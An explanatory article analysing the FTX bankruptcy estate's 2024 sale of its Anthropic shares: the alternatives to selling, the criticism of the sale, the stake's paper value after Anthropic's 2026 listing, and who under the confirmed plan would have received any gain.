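AI start-ups could decline quickly. On 19 March 2024, three days before FTX signed its first sale, Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, which investors had valued at $4 billion the year before. Anthropic was in a stronger position, but it was competing with companies that had far more money.

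FTX also couldn't count on finding buyers whenever it wanted, since the shares had no public market and Anthropic could refuse a buyer. If FTX had turned down $30 a share, it would have needed investors to still want such a large block later.

### The case for holding

By early 2024 Anthropic had released Claude and attracted billions of dollars from Amazon and other investors. It then grew far faster than its share price had implied. According to Grigera Naón, its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that it raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, more than 50 times its valuation when FTX sold its shares.

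FTX did not need the cash in March 2024. It could not pay most creditors until a court-approved plan took effect, which happened in January 2025. It could therefore have kept the shares for most of 2024 without delaying anyone's payment, but creditors would then have voted on the plan without knowing how much the shares would sell for.

FTX could also have sold some shares and held the rest. Selling half at $30 a share would have raised $668 million, and the other half would have been worth about $21.6 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading. FTX held back a third of its shares in March but sold them in the second sale.

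A trust could also have held the shares for creditors and paid the creditors when it later sold them. FTX was already planning a trust for other purposes. The papers it filed in August 2024 included a "Liquidating Trust Agreement", according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order*.

FTX could have let each creditor choose between cash and a stake in such a trust. For example, a creditor owed $3,000 could have taken the equivalent of 100 shares at $30, which would have been worth about $97,000 at the end of the first day of trading. Creditors who needed money would have taken cash. Some claims belonged to professional investors who had bought them from customers and were better able to wait. In a May 2024 headline, Fortune called these "bankruptcy traders" the biggest winners from FTX's repayments.

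Giving creditors the shares directly would have been harder. Anthropic would have had to accept thousands of new shareholders, and US law generally requires a company with 2,000 or more registered shareholders to publish its accounts. A trust could have avoided much of this by acting as a single shareholder, but it would still have needed Anthropic's agreement.

The closest known proposal at the time to keeping the shares was a request by Kavuri and three other customers to bid for them with their claims instead of cash. Reports of the February 2024 hearing do not mention anyone asking for a trust or a minimum holding period, but creditors may have suggested one in private or in other court papers.

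### Criticism of the sale

Bankman-Fried criticised the sale in a New York Times interview published on 16 November 2026, three days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Grigera Naón reports that Bankman-Fried was frustrated with the administrators who took over FTX after it collapsed. Cryptonews' *Sam Bankman-Fried Says Handing FTX to CEO John Ray Was ‘Biggest Mistake’* describes a broader complaint he made in an earlier interview from prison.

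He is right that the shares later rose enormously, but he had bought them with customers' money, and those customers had not agreed to a long-term bet on AI. Grigera Naón's article includes no reply from the estate. The closest thing to one is the February 2024 motion, in which FTX argued that selling at suitable times would benefit "all stakeholders", as Blockworks reported.

Some customers made a similar complaint about FTX's cryptocurrency. In 2024 the estate sold a large amount of "locked" SOL, tokens that their owner could not yet trade, for much less than the market price of ordinary SOL. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in the crypto publication Decrypt, puts the sale at 25 to 30 million tokens at about $64 each. SOL rose to $293.31 in January 2025 but was down to $68.50 by 20 November 2026, so the estate would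 have gained only about 7% by holding the tokens until then.

Basis Desk also mentions FTX's stake in Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor. The estate sold the stake in 2023 for $200,000, the same amount FTX had paid. SpaceX later agreed to buy Anysphere at a reported valuation of $60 billion.

### What the shares would be worth now

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic split each of its ordinary shares into ten, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). FTX had held preferred shares, which usually convert into ordinary shares when a company lists, at a ratio adjusted for any split. Its 44.54 million shares would therefore have become about 445.4 million ordinary shares.

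Anthropic has two classes of ordinary shares, one voting and one non-voting. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the two have the same rights apart from voting and conversion, so the class FTX would have received makes little difference to the shares' value.

Anthropic sold shares to investors at $83 before trading began on 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). At the closing price, FTX's former holding was worth $43.3 billion, about 32 times what the estate had received for it.

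AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reported that the shares fell to a low of $73.85 in late November and then recovered quickly. They traded at about $119.68 on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), and ended that day at a record closing price.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of FTX's former holding | Multiple of sale proceeds |
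|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $43.3 billion | 32 |
| Late November, low | $73.85 | $32.9 billion | 25 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $47.4 billion | 35 |
| 3 December, during trading | about $119.68 | $53.3 billion | 40 |

These are paper values. Early shareholders often have to wait months after a listing before they can sell, and selling hundreds of millions of shares would probably have pushed the price down.

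EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) gives a much higher figure of $117.6 billion, which is 7.84% of a possible $1.5 trillion valuation. FTX held 7.84% in early 2024, but Anthropic has issued many more shares since then. The article acknowledges that its calculation ignores this dilution.

Grigera Naón's figures suggest that the correct percentage is roughly 2.5%. A price of $78 a share, the top of the range that Anthropic proposed before listing, valued the company at roughly $1.4 trillion. That implies about 18 billion shares, compared with FTX's 445.4 million. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, FTX's stake would have been worth about $37 billion. A value of $117.6 billion would have required a share price of $264, more than twice the record of $123.18 that EconoTimes reported on 3 December.

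Anthropic issued many of the new shares to raise money. In May 2026, investors paid $65 billion for almost 7% of the company. Anthropic has raised $141 billion in total, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Who would have received the gain

FTX filed its plan in December 2023 and revised it several times between May and September 2024. Dorsey approved it in October 2024, by which time resignations had reduced the official committee from nine members to three. The plan took effect on 3 January 2025. In simplified form, it paid people in this order:

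1. The costs of the bankruptcy, such as lawyers' fees, and certain claims with legal priority, such as some taxes.
2. Customers and other ordinary creditors, up to the petition-date value of their claims.
3. Interest to those creditors, at 9% a year from the petition date.
4. Government claims that the agencies had agreed to place behind those of the creditors.
5. Shareholders, to a very limited extent.

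The largest government claim, for $4 billion, came from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives trading. The CFTC agreed that this money could go to customers and to people who had lent FTX cryptocurrency, through the "Supplemental Remission Fund" in the August version of the plan (FTX, 2024). These creditors could therefore receive more than their claims and interest, but only if the estate had enough money left.

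Under a separate settlement, holders of FTX's preferred shares could receive up to $230 million from property the US government had seized. FTX's ordinary shareholders were due nothing.

A customer with a $1,000 claim was owed about $1,190, including interest, when the plan took effect. If the estate had made another $42 billion from Anthropic, that customer would have shared in the $4 billion fund, which was less than a tenth of the gain. The rest would have gone to other government claims and then, in principle, to shareholders. A court will not normally force shareholders to accept a plan that pays creditors more than they are owed.

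Much of the money might even have been owed to Bankman-Fried, who had owned about 90% of Alameda, the company that bought the Anthropic shares. He would probably not have kept it, because the judge at his criminal trial had ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the creditors' position. Suppose a bankrupt company owes a creditor $100 plus $20 in interest, and nothing more. It has $95 in cash and shares worth $25. It can sell the shares now or hold them, with an equal chance that they rise tenfold or lose 80% of their value.

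| | Sell now | Hold, and the shares rise | Hold, and the shares fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares | $25 | $250 | $5 |
| Creditor receives | $120 | $120 | $100 |
| Left for others | $0 | $225 | $0 |

If the company held the shares, they would be worth $127.50 on average, about five times their current price, so holding would be an excellent bet for the company's shareholders. But the creditor would receive only $110 on average, compared with $120 from an immediate sale.

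The result changes if the company is further from full repayment. With only $60 in cash, it could pay the creditor $85 by selling the shares now. If it held them, the creditor would receive either $120 or $65, an average of $92.50. In early 2024 FTX was between these two cases. Its lawyers expected to repay customers in full but could not promise it, so creditors could gain from a rise in the shares as well as lose from a fall.

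The order of payment was also still open to negotiation when FTX sold its shares. The 9% interest rate, for instance, came from a settlement. Many courts would have used a rate based on government bonds, which was below 5% when FTX filed for bankruptcy. If the estate had still owned a fast-growing stake in Anthropic, customers could have pushed for a higher rate or a larger fund, and the CFTC might have agreed to give up more for their benefit. The confirmed plan is therefore only a rough guide to what creditors would have received from a much larger estate. Creditors who had chosen shares instead of cash would have had no limit on their gain under the plan.

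### Was it a bad decision at the time?

The price investors paid in 2024 gives a rough idea of how unlikely such a large rise seemed. Suppose they wanted an average return of 20% a year for such a risky investment. They would then have needed to expect a $30 share to be worth about $49 by November 2026. It was actually worth about $972, adjusted for the split. If investors had seen more than about a 5% chance of that, it would have been worth paying more than $30, even if the shares would otherwise be worthless.

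This estimate has a weakness, because some buyers may have been willing to pay more than FTX's fixed price. But there is little reason to think FTX's managers, whose job was to wind up a crypto exchange, should have been much more optimistic about Anthropic than professional technology investors.

The limit on creditors' gains does not fully justify selling everything. FTX's managers had a duty to get good value for the estate as a whole, including anyone who would be paid after the creditors. The case for selling also weakened during the spring. In May 2024 FTX announced that it expected to have $14.5 billion to $16.3 billion to pay out, while it owed creditors about $11 billion before interest. It then sold its last 15 million shares for $452 million. Even if those shares had become worthless, the estate could probably still have paid its creditors in full with interest. Those 15 million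 shares would have been worth $14.6 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading.

Even if FTX had kept the shares in 2024, it might have sold them before 2026. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $61.5 billion in March 2025, more than three times its valuation a year earlier. FTX's managers would have been under pressure to take that profit, and if they had sold then, they would still have missed most of the later rise.
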